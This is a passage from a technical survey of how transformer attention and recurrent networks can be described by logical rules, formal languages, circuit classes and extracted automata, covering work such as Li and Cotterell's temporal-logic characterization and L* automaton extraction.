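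A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature activates on the word "games", and does so more strongly when the word has already appeared several times. In the examples that Friedman and colleagues print, its activation is 0.79 in a passage with four occurrences, 0.63 in one with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 in two passages with two. A head can produce this pattern by dividing its attention between the repeated word and the token that starts the text. If each occurrence gets weight 1 and the start token gets weight $w$, then $n$ occurrences together receive a share of $n/(n+w)$, which rises with $n$.

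Counting rules can also compare two kinds of token. Suppose a head attends equally to $n$ tokens with a value of +1 and $m$ tokens with a value of −1, and to nothing else. Its output is

$$\frac{n - m}{n + m}$$

With three promoting tokens and one suppressing token, the output is 0.5. With one promoting token and three suppressing tokens, it is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The feature is therefore active only in the first case. Both texts contain the same two kinds of token, so any list of rules about which tokens are present or absent gives the same result for both.

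No finite list of rules such as "at least five promoting tokens" works for texts of every length, for the same reason as with the graph network that compared its P-neighbours and Q-neighbours. A finite list works if texts have a maximum length, but it grows with that maximum. Logics with a majority operator can express the comparison directly.

The softmax makes every head a weighted vote. The denominator of the attention weights is always positive, so an output feature is active exactly when the values, each multiplied by the exponential of its position's score, add up to more than zero. Skip-gram and absence rules approximate this vote. For example, if a suppressing token contributes −10 and each promoting token contributes +1, the absence rule is correct for up to ten promoting tokens and wrong for more.

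### How well the rules fit

For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. For the weight-based ranking, they multiplied the two scores. For the gradient-based ranking, they ran the model on some texts and measured how sensitive the output feature was to each pair's attention score. The description joins the top pairs with "or", so it predicts that the output feature is active whenever any of them is present.

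They sampled 100 output features from every head. To test the rules for a feature, they collected the 100 text prefixes that activated it most and 100 random prefixes that didn't activate it, and set half aside for evaluation. (The paper's appendix gives 150 of each.) Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict. They correspond to soundness and completeness, but are measured on a sample.

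Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision. F1, which combines precision and recall, was lower in later layers, where features also needed more rules.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a weak check on precision. A random prefix rarely resembles the texts that activate a feature, so it is unlikely to contain a near miss such as a Twitter address. A list of skip-grams can therefore score well even if it ignores every exception. The test also leaves out weak activations.

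To look for exceptions, the team took the strongest pair for each output feature and searched for a distractor, a key feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. They found one for most output features, and more often in later layers. For the first layer, the paper gives the share as over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. These figures come from the weights alone, so they don't show how often distractors occur in real text. Between 5 and 25 percent of the texts that contained a pair also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average.

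For features in the first layer, the team also placed one or more copies of the word that most activates the distractor before texts that contained the pair. The output feature's average activation fell as they added copies. This supports the absence rules, but any extra word takes up some attention, so a comparison with random words would strengthen the evidence.

### Scores that depend on many features

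An attention score is a sum over all pairs of active features, but the rules assume that one feature at each position determines where the head attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, splits attention scores into contributions from feature pairs in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two feature interactions direct attention to the earlier "Sue". One matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and the other matches names of aunts and uncles with each other.

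Because the scores are added inside an exponential, their effects on the attention weight multiply. A position that satisfies both conditions gets far more attention than one that satisfies either alone, so the combination resembles an "and". A list of skip-grams would misdescribe this combination by joining the two pairs with "or".

Kamath and colleagues tested this kind of account by intervention. In a similar text about an Aunt Sally, they scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the relevant heads compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and suspect that other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. Their method doesn't yet automatically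 explain why a head attends to one position over another, which is what absence rules are about.

One pair of features may still dominate in some heads. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses features from a related method, found that interactions were quite sparse and that one pair interacted much more strongly than any other in an example text.

Friedman and colleagues list further limits. Their search assumes that the feature that attracts attention also determines the output. But for a feature that responds to a preceding adjective, position might determine where the head attends, while the word's meaning determines what it writes. A meaningful feature may also be spread over several heads, which an autoencoder trained on one head can't capture. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, calls this attention superposition and mentions a toy model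 that exhibits it. In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens, but in later layers they depend on earlier computation. Tracing them back to tokens makes the rules longer, and the method leaves out what the feed-forward layers contribute.

The autoencoder's features might not be the best atoms either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices themselves into parts, two of which respond to opening brackets and similar delimiters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in queries and keys without training an autoencoder.

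### Python programs for attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use a much richer language, Python, to describe heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a language model samples of a head's attention weights and asked it for a function that predicts the weights from the text. They did this for every head in four models, which gave 1,664 programs for about $150. To score a program, they took the smaller of the predicted and real weights for each pair of positions, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones.

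The best program for each head in GPT-2 small scored 69 percent on average, though the paper's appendix gives 61 percent. For 96 percent of the heads, the best program was one written for a different head. Many of the programs just attend to the first token, so a program can score well without capturing anything specific to the head.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs causally, by replacing heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. Using programs of the wrong type raised it by over 1,000 percent when only 5 to 10 percent of the heads were replaced. However, the best-matched heads were replaced first, and some of those have very little effect. In TinyLlama, one of the models, deleting the heads was no worse than replacing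 them until about a quarter were gone.

These programs worked better in later layers, whereas Friedman's rules worked worse there. The two results are compatible because the programs predict only which positions a head attends to, while the rules predict when a particular output feature is active.

### Binding names to attributes

Skip-gram rules apply to particular features, so they handle questions about arbitrary names poorly. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question of what Ann loves, a list of skip-grams would need a rule for every combination of name and food. A single first-order rule with shared variables is enough: `loves(p, f) and asked(p) → answer(f)`. This operation is a database join, which matches two records on a common entry. Attention suits it well because a head's query and key matrices can give a high score to any two positions that hold the same name.

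To use such a match, the model must first bind each name to its attribute. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that it does this by adding the same abstract identifier to the vectors of both. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied this explanation by training small transformers on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", and intervening on the identifiers. The answer changed as predicted in only 23 percent of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens, but in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. A network without attention also reached 100 percent, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture.

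In large language models, the identifier appears to be partly a position in a list. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models record the order of entities separately from their content, then use that order to retrieve the attribute at the same position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this mechanism works poorly for long lists and that models combine it with two others.

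To separate the mechanisms, they ran the model on two texts. The base text says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source text says that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieves the answer in the base run, they replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the source run. Each mechanism predicts a different answer after this replacement.

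| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second in the list" | jam |
| Lexical | "the one bound to Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question gives the food and asks for the person. In "Ann loves pie", the position of "Ann" can't receive information from "pie", because attention only reaches earlier positions. To check that the copied vector held a pointer and not the answer, the team used a source text whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the base text. The model didn't answer "cod" after this swap, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later.

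When the list contained 20 groups of three entities each, the positional mechanism determined the answer of a small Gemma model near the ends of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of its behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then gave every entry $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

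The positions $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with position. This formula predicted the model's answer probabilities after swaps with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A description that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all entries as equally likely. The team found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

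The lexical term corresponds to the first-order rule above. The full formula is another weighted vote, and its blurred positions have no natural counterpart in first-order logic. A rule that answers every such question correctly would describe the task, but it would leave out the errors the model makes when it mixes up neighbouring entries in a long list.

### Joins over three positions

An attention score involves only two positions. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) used two tasks on a list of $N$ numbers to show how much this matters. Match2 is to determine, for each number $x_i$, whether the list contains an $x_j$ such that $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of $M$. Match3 is to determine whether the list contains two numbers that, together with $x_i$, add up to a multiple of $M$.

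A single head can compute Match2. We can represent each number $x$ by the angle $\theta = 2\pi x/M$, with query vector $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ and key vector $(\cos\theta_j, -\sin\theta_j)$. Their dot product is $\cos(\theta_i + \theta_j)$, which is largest exactly when $x_i + x_j$ is a multiple of $M$, so large weights can concentrate attention on a match. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer can't compute Match3 unless the number of heads, the size of their vectors or the numerical precision grows with the length of the list.

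*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proved that even infinite precision doesn't help. The proof divides the input into two parts. At the position that gives the answer, each head adds up the contributions from each part separately, then combines the two totals. Each part therefore affects the answer only through a few numbers per head, which can't record all the ways its tokens might combine with tokens in the other part.

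The same limit applies to simple chains of facts. *Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) gives the example of a text that says Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada, then asks which country Sam lives in. It cites a proof that a single layer needs almost $n$ heads to answer such questions about $n$ items. Two layers are enough, because the first can retrieve "Toronto" and the second can use it to retrieve "Canada".

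This works because Sam lives in only one city. If each object can have many partners, as in the rule `R(x,z) and S(z,y) → T(x,y)`, a head that attends to all of x's partners blends them. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer can't compute this join either unless its size grows with the input, and they see no apparent solution with any fixed number of layers. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that adding layers doesn't let transformers compute Match3 efficiently, and *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) gives a similar conditional result for a related three-way task. In experiments on Match3, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that standard attention performed worse than methods that compare three positions at once, even with more data and layers.

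Ordinary language may rarely need such joins. Sanford and colleagues suggest that a model can usually identify a subject, verb and object by matching words in pairs, because the words contain clues about which others they belong with.

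## Temporal logic and idealized transformers

The skip-gram and absence rules for attention heads belong to a very small logic, whose formulas can refer only to the current position and what came before it. Theorists have proved that certain idealized transformers can compute exactly what a logic of this kind can express. The proofs are based on the architecture and cover every setting of the weights, but each holds only under particular assumptions about attention, numerical precision and positions.

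### Two logics for strings

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false at a position in a string. Its atoms name the symbol at that position, and one can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The operator P looks backwards: $\mathsf{P}\psi$ is true if $\psi$ held at some earlier position. Evaluated just after the end of a string, the formula

$$\neg\,\mathsf{P}\,(\text{close} \wedge \neg\,\mathsf{P}\,\text{open})$$

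means that no closing bracket lacks an earlier opening bracket. This is the earlier bracket rule, which first-order logic with order states by naming the two positions $x$ and $y$.

Full LTL has further operators, including "since". The formula $\psi_1\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi_2$ is true if $\psi_2$ held at some earlier position and $\psi_1$ has held at every position in between. Hans Kamp proved that full LTL and first-order logic with order define the same sets of strings, as Lin and Barcelo recount. These sets are the star-free languages, which one can build from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition.

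If we take features as atoms, the skip-gram rule `[k] … [q] → u` becomes $q \wedge \mathsf{P}k$, and an exception for $k'$ adds $\neg\mathsf{P}k'$. Even full LTL cannot express the rule that compares the numbers of promoting and suppressing tokens.

### Softmax attention at fixed precision

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) considered transformers that store every number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input. These transformers use ordinary softmax attention without positional encodings, and a strict mask lets each position attend only to earlier positions. They accept or reject a string based on the final vector at an end marker. Li and Cotterell proved that these transformers recognize exactly the languages that LTL can define with P as its only temporal operator.

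This logic is weak because a statement of the form $\mathsf{P}\psi$ starts out false and stays true once it becomes true. A formula with $k$ past operators therefore corresponds to an automaton whose state consists of $k$ bits that can switch on but never off, so the automaton can't return to a state it has left. Li and Cotterell prove that past-only LTL defines exactly the languages of finite automata that never return to a state they have left.

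Some very simple languages fall outside this class because an automaton that recognizes them must return to states it has left. To check that a string is `ab` repeated, it must alternate between a state for reading `a` and a state for reading `b`. To check that a string ends in `b`, it must switch states whenever the last symbol changes. An automaton can check that a string begins with `b` without returning to a state it has left.

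The numbers in the network can take only finitely many values, so Li and Cotterell can translate the network into formulas by constructing one for each value of each vector entry at each layer. Each formula is true at exactly those positions where the entry has that value. For the input layer, the formula lists the symbols whose vectors have that value in that entry. For a feed-forward layer, it lists every combination of inputs that produces the value.

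Attention is harder because it sums terms from arbitrarily many positions. The denominator of the softmax is a sum of nonnegative numbers, so the running total never decreases, and it can take only finitely many values. In Li and Cotterell's simplified case, the only values are 0, 1 and infinity. The sum is 0 if every term is 0, 1 if exactly one term is 1 and none is infinite, and infinity otherwise. A formula can express "at least two earlier positions satisfy $\psi$" as $\mathsf{P}(\psi \wedge \mathsf{P}\psi)$, and can count up to any other fixed number in the same way.

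The numerator may contain negative values, but only a limited number of its terms matter. The weights sum to one, so if the smallest positive number the network can store is 1/1000, at most 1,000 positions can have a weight above zero. A formula can therefore list all the possibilities for these terms.

**From formula to network.** Each part of the formula gets its own entry in the vector, which is 1 where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. Feed-forward layers compute "not" and "and" with the same formulas as in Łukasiewicz logic. For $\mathsf{P}\psi$, a head spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions where $\psi$ is true and copies the 1 stored there.

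This fails on long strings because, if too many earlier positions satisfy $\psi$, each one's share of the attention rounds to zero and the head outputs 0. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second attention layer. The table follows their example, in which the weights round to zero if a head attends to more than one position.

| Quantity | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\psi$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
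| A: first attempt at $\mathsf{P}\psi$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $\psi$ and A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: second head, attending to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first attempt is wrong at positions 4 and 5, which have two earlier positions where $\psi$ is true. B is true only where $\psi$ holds and the first attempt succeeded, so it can be true at no more positions than the head's limit allows. The second head can therefore attend to all of them without its weights vanishing. The last row is the correct value of $\mathsf{P}\psi$.

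The theorem depends on details that differ in real models. Most transformers let a position attend to itself, and Li and Cotterell prove that this makes the idealized network strictly weaker. Without positional encodings, such a network computes identical vectors for the first two symbols of a string that begins `bb`, so it can't distinguish one `b` from two. Positional encodings add power by acting like extra atoms about position numbers. It is still unknown which atoms the usual encodings supply.

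### Training on languages inside and outside the logic

Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers of this type on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times, with different learning rates and random seeds, and counted a language as learned if at least one run was 100 percent accurate. In the table, b₀ and b₁ are two different symbols.

| Language | Strings it accepts | Past-only formula | Best run | Average |
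|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | begin with `b` | yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| PT-2 | have a `b` somewhere after an `a` | yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| LDP-1 | have b₁ only before the first `a`, b₀ only after it | yes | 100% | 97.3% |
| LDP-2 | like LDP-1, with three stages | yes | 100% | 100% |
| RDP-1 | have b₁ only before the last `a`, b₀ only after it | no | 90.0% | 71.1% |
| DYCK-(1,1) | repeat `ab` | no | 87.7% | 71.5% |
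| LAST | end with `b` | no | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| LT-2 | have a `b` directly after an `a` | no | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| PARITY | have an even number of `b`s | no | 52.1% | 50.6% |

LDP-1 and RDP-1 are mirror images, but only LDP-1 has a past-only formula. When an automaton for RDP-1 reads an `a`, the input so far doesn't determine whether that `a` is the last one. If a b₁ follows, the `a` was not the last, and the automaton must return to a state where it needs another `a`. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100 percent on every language, so the training data were sufficient.

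The results agree with the theorem in every case, but the theorem doesn't explain the failures. Its negative half depends on attention weights rounding to zero, which happens only on very long strings. Li and Cotterell point out that with the 32-bit numbers they used, a head could still attend evenly to every position in their longest test strings. Something about training must have kept the networks within the logic, since their arithmetic didn't restrict them to it at those lengths.

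In a second experiment, transformers predicted the next symbol, and a prediction counted as correct if the language allowed that symbol next. The best runs scored 100 percent on LDP-1 and LDP-2. On RDP-1 the best run reached 98.3 percent, but the average was 73.6 percent.

The team then trained probes to read the automaton's current state from the outputs of all the layers. A linear probe could separate the states for LDP-1 and LDP-2. For RDP-1, the states overlapped, and even a nonlinear probe made mistakes. This fits the claim that the networks failed to learn RDP-1's automaton. The results for LDP-1 and LDP-2 are weaker evidence about how the networks compute. Different states allow different next symbols, so a network that predicts these symbols well must distinguish the states somehow, whether or not it updates them one symbol at a time. The team didn't intervene on the internal states.

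### Hard attention and the most recent match

Many proofs replace softmax with unique hard attention, in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score and a fixed rule breaks ties. Lin and Barcelo report that Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved that strictly masked transformers with unique hard attention and no positional encodings recognize exactly the star-free languages. These are the same languages that full LTL can define.

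The extra power comes from breaking ties in favour of the most recent position, which lets a head compute "since". *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) describes how. To evaluate $\psi_1\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi_2$, the head finds the most recent earlier position where $\psi_1$ is false or $\psi_2$ is true. If $\psi_2$ is true there, the formula holds, because $\psi_1$ has held ever since. If $\psi_2$ is false there, the formula fails, because $\psi_1$ is also false there, which rules out every earlier position. The same tie-breaking lets a head look at the symbol just before the current one, which is enough to check that a string repeats `ab`. If ties go to the earliest position instead, the transformer is only as expressive as the logic with only P.

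Hard attention is usually introduced as a simplification of softmax, but the theorem of Li and Cotterell implies that it is more powerful than softmax at fixed precision, at least in networks with strict masks and no positional encodings. But they also show that averaging hard attention, which splits its attention equally among all positions with the highest score, has exactly the same power as softmax in this setting.

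### Precision that grows with the input

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) argues that fixed precision is an artificial restriction. The paper calculates that evenly spread attention rounds to zero when a text is longer than about 2,000 tokens for 8-bit numbers, or 67 million for a common 16-bit format. For bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the limit is $2^{134}$ tokens, far longer than any text.

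They instead let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a head to attend evenly to everything. They proved that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express every such transformer. The quantifier $\mathsf{M}i$ means "for at least half of all positions $i$". For example,

$$\mathsf{M}i\;a(i)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{M}j\;b(j)\;\wedge\;\neg\exists k,\ell\,\bigl(a(k)\wedge b(\ell)\wedge \ell<k\bigr)$$

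describes strings of `a`s followed by equally many `b`s. At least half the symbols must be `a` and at least half `b`, so the numbers are equal, and the last part forbids a `b` before an `a`. This result is only an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of the logic have no equivalent transformer.

Lin and Barcelo describe a version of temporal logic that can count, which gives a lower bound on what softmax transformers can compute if their precision isn't limited. Its formulas can compare how many earlier positions satisfy different conditions, and these transformers can compute all of them. The logic can't define parity, but it can define correctly matched brackets, where opening and closing brackets are equally frequent and closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point.

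### Circuits, padding and chain of thought

Many of the same results can be stated in terms of circuits made of logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows polynomially with the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that AC⁰ corresponds to first-order logic with an atom for the binary digits of a position number, and that adding majority quantifiers gives TC⁰. Parity and majority are in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

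Circuits suit transformers because both have a fixed depth. To prove an upper bound, one builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and connects them. Picking the highest score needs only simple gates, whereas averaging over all positions with logarithmic precision needs majority gates.

| Transformer | Logic or class | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or averaging hard attention, fixed precision, strict mask, no positional encodings | LTL with only P | exact |
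| Unique hard attention to the latest best match, strict mask, no positional encodings | full LTL, star-free languages | exact |
| Unique hard attention with any positional encodings | AC⁰ | upper bound |
| Softmax attention, fixed precision | AC⁰ | upper bound |
| Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | first-order logic with majority, TC⁰ | upper bound |
| Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision, polynomial padding | TC⁰ | exact |
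| Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision, polynomial chain of thought | polynomial time | exact |

Some of the upper bounds are tighter than others. AC⁰ contains problems that no transformer with unique hard attention can solve. Still, with suitable positional encodings, such a transformer can recognize palindromes, which no finite automaton can. For softmax attention, Kolaitis and Sengupta call the bounds essentially tight, but their result requires vectors whose size grows polynomially with the input, while real models have vectors of a fixed size.

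Padding closes the gap for TC⁰ in a different way. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) appends blank tokens to the input to give the network more positions to compute at. In the construction, each token represents one way of assigning positions to a formula's variables, and each layer evaluates one level of nesting. A formula with $k$ variables needs about $n^k$ tokens for an input of length $n$, so a formula with three variables needs about a billion tokens for an input of 1,000 symbols. The theorem shows what padding makes possible in principle, but the construction is impractical.

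Blank tokens keep the computation parallel, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. If the network writes its own intermediate tokens, each can depend on the ones before. With a polynomial number of such tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With a logarithmic number, they stay within TC⁰. Claims that a single pass can't solve every Horn problem rest on the unproved assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed this as unknown in August 2026.

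### How much shorter a transformer can be

Two formalisms can express the same languages but need descriptions of very different sizes. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that transformers with unique hard attention can be exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent LTL formula, and doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent finite automaton. They measure a transformer's size as the number of bits needed to write it down, including its weights.

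The gap comes from a small transformer that can check a very long count. The proof encodes the steps of a Turing machine as a grid of tiles, but the idea is easier to follow if we write the count directly into the string. The string is a sequence of rows, each with $2^n$ cells. Each cell contains its column number in $n$ bits, then one binary digit and a mark for whether a carry arrives from the previous cell. The digits of a row form a $2^n$-digit number. The transformer must accept only if the first row is all zeros, each later row is one more than the row before, and the last row is all ones.

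All the necessary checks are local. One head looks at the previous cell to check that the column number has gone up by one, or returned to zero at the start of a row, and that the carry is right. Another head looks at the cell in the same column of the previous row and checks that the digit has flipped exactly when a carry arrived there. It finds that cell by comparing the bits $b_1, \dots, b_n$ of the column numbers:

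$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(b_k(i)\,b_k(j) + (1-b_k(i))(1-b_k(j))\bigr)$$

Each term is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 otherwise, so the score is highest when the column numbers match. Breaking ties in favour of the latest position selects the previous row. The score is a dot product of vectors with $2n$ entries, and the transformer's size grows only polynomially with $n$.

The only string it accepts has $2^{2^n}$ rows. For $n = 2$, there are 16 rows of four cells. For $n = 10$, each row has 1,024 cells, and the number of rows has 309 digits. If an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton that accepts only this string needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. If an LTL formula of size $m$ accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in $m$, so a formula for this string must have size exponential in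 $n$. A recurrent network at fixed precision must also be exponentially large, because it needs as many distinct states as the automaton.

Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any such transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger, whereas the earlier method gave a doubly exponential increase. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is only polynomially larger. The comparison with automata is less one-sided, because the best known translation from star-free automata to transformers can also cause an exponential increase.

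Short descriptions are harder to analyse. The team proved that deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is equally hard. For deterministic finite automata, both problems take polynomial time. Checking whether an LTL formula correctly describes a transformer is no easier, since the formula "false" is correct exactly when the transformer accepts nothing.

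These are worst cases, and they rely on transformers built around enormous counters. If ties go to the earliest position, the upper bound for the first question falls to nondeterministic exponential time. The team left open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers are. Their construction doesn't directly apply to them because it requires picking out the most recent match, which such transformers can't do in general.

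### Using the theorems to interpret a network

Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in their 2022 paper that descriptions extracted from transformers could be written in majority logic. Every log-precision transformer can be expressed as a sentence in this logic, and each part of the sentence is a constraint on the input that a person can read. They did not extract any sentences from transformers.

The existing translations are unlikely to produce a readable formula. Li and Cotterell's method needs a formula for every value of every vector entry. For vectors with 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, and 16-bit numbers, that makes about 50 million formulas per layer. Each feed-forward formula also has to list combinations of inputs, of which there can be $2^{12{,}288}$. The translation by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses a formula for every possible value of the whole vector, so it can need $2^{12{,}288}$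 formulas. Some transformers have no short LTL formula, so a better translation method would not always help.

Like the Łukasiewicz formulas for ReLU networks, these formulas are faithful to the network's internal computation but don't explain it, since they are built from facts such as "entry 17 equals 0.25".

Even a short, exact description can be uninformative. Merrill and Sabharwal use their theorem to show that the output of any log-precision transformer equals one binary digit of the result of a single integer division. The two integers depend on the network and the input, so everything one would want explained is in how they are defined.

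The theorems are more useful for ruling descriptions out. If someone claims that a network of Li and Cotterell's type checks for repeated `ab` on strings of every length, the theorem guarantees a counterexample. However, the theorem doesn't give the counterexample's length, and with bfloat16 numbers the weights may not vanish until the string is longer than any real input.

Training also doesn't necessarily produce the construction in Li and Cotterell's proof. They didn't look for it in their trained networks, which didn't need the second head at the lengths tested. The networks didn't reliably learn even the right outputs. The language of strings that contain an `a` has the formula $\mathsf{P}a$, with a single operator, but the 15 transformers trained on it averaged only 88.8 percent accuracy.

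## Finite automata in recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network resembles a finite automaton much more closely than a transformer does. It keeps a single vector $h$, called the hidden state, and updates it after every symbol:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

An automaton works the same way but has only finitely many states, whereas $h$ can take an enormous number of values. Extracting an automaton therefore requires grouping vectors that behave alike. Methods from the 1990s fixed the groups in advance, for example by cutting every neuron's range into equal intervals. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) instead generates candidate automata with Angluin's L* algorithm and uses the hidden states only to look for mistakes in the candidates.

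### How L* finds the states

Two strings lead to the same state of an automaton if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same answer. L* keeps a table with a row for each string and a column for each continuation, and fills in every cell with a membership query. For parity, the empty continuation is enough:

| String | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | even | first state |
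| `0` | even | same state as the empty string |
| `1` | odd | new state |
| `10` | odd | same state as `1` |
| `11` | even | same state as the empty string |

L* must determine where each symbol leads from each state, so it queries `10` and `11` once `1` has become a state. The five queries so far determine the two-state automaton for parity, and the first equivalence query succeeds.

Other languages need more columns. Suppose the network accepts a string if its number of 1s is a multiple of three. It rejects both `1` and `11`, so L* puts them in the same state and proposes an automaton that rejects `111`. The network accepts `111`, so the equivalence query returns it as a counterexample. L* then adds the continuation `1` as a second column. This separates the two strings, because the network rejects `1` followed by `1` but accepts `11` followed by `1`. The resulting automaton has three states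 and is correct.

### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries by comparing L*'s automaton with a second, cruder one whose states are regions of the space of hidden vectors. At first, a single region covers the whole space. The procedure then explores strings, starting with the shortest, and records for each one which region the network's hidden vector falls in and which state L*'s automaton reaches.

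A conflict arises when two strings fall in the same region but reach different states in L*'s automaton. That automaton has no redundant states, so there is some continuation that, when added to both strings, leads it to accept one and reject the other. The procedure runs the network on both extended strings. If the network disagrees with L*'s automaton on either, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region was too large, so a classifier splits it in two and the exploration starts again. The first split instead cuts along ten dimensions at once, because the procedure might otherwise accept a tiny automaton that is wrong.

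If no conflicts remain, every region corresponds to a state of L*'s automaton, and the network's updates between regions match the automaton's transitions. This is some evidence about the network's steps as well as its outputs, but it is limited because the procedure works out each region's transitions from a single vector inside it. Weiss and colleagues also point out that the two automata can agree with each other without being equivalent to the network.

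### Perfect scores and wrong languages

The team first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. One contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and another contains those with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The method recovered the right automaton from each of seven trained networks in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on larger random automata, and for 36 of them the method stopped at exactly the automaton that had generated the training data. On some of the same networks, a 1990s-style method that divides each neuron's range in two produced automata with over 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

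The next language was balanced brackets, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere. Two networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, including strings nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L* proposed handled brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. After 400 seconds, the automaton had reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When the team looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3, because a random string is very unlikely to contain deeply nested, balanced brackets.

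The first network accepts an unbalanced string, which was one of its last counterexamples, so it had not learned the intended language despite its perfect score. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within five seconds the method found that the LSTM accepts `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no mistakes in 400 seconds.

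However, the method could not describe the email network. L*'s automaton had 134 states when time ran out, and it did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton matches this network. L* can still be useful for testing a network when it doesn't produce a description.

### An automaton that forms during training

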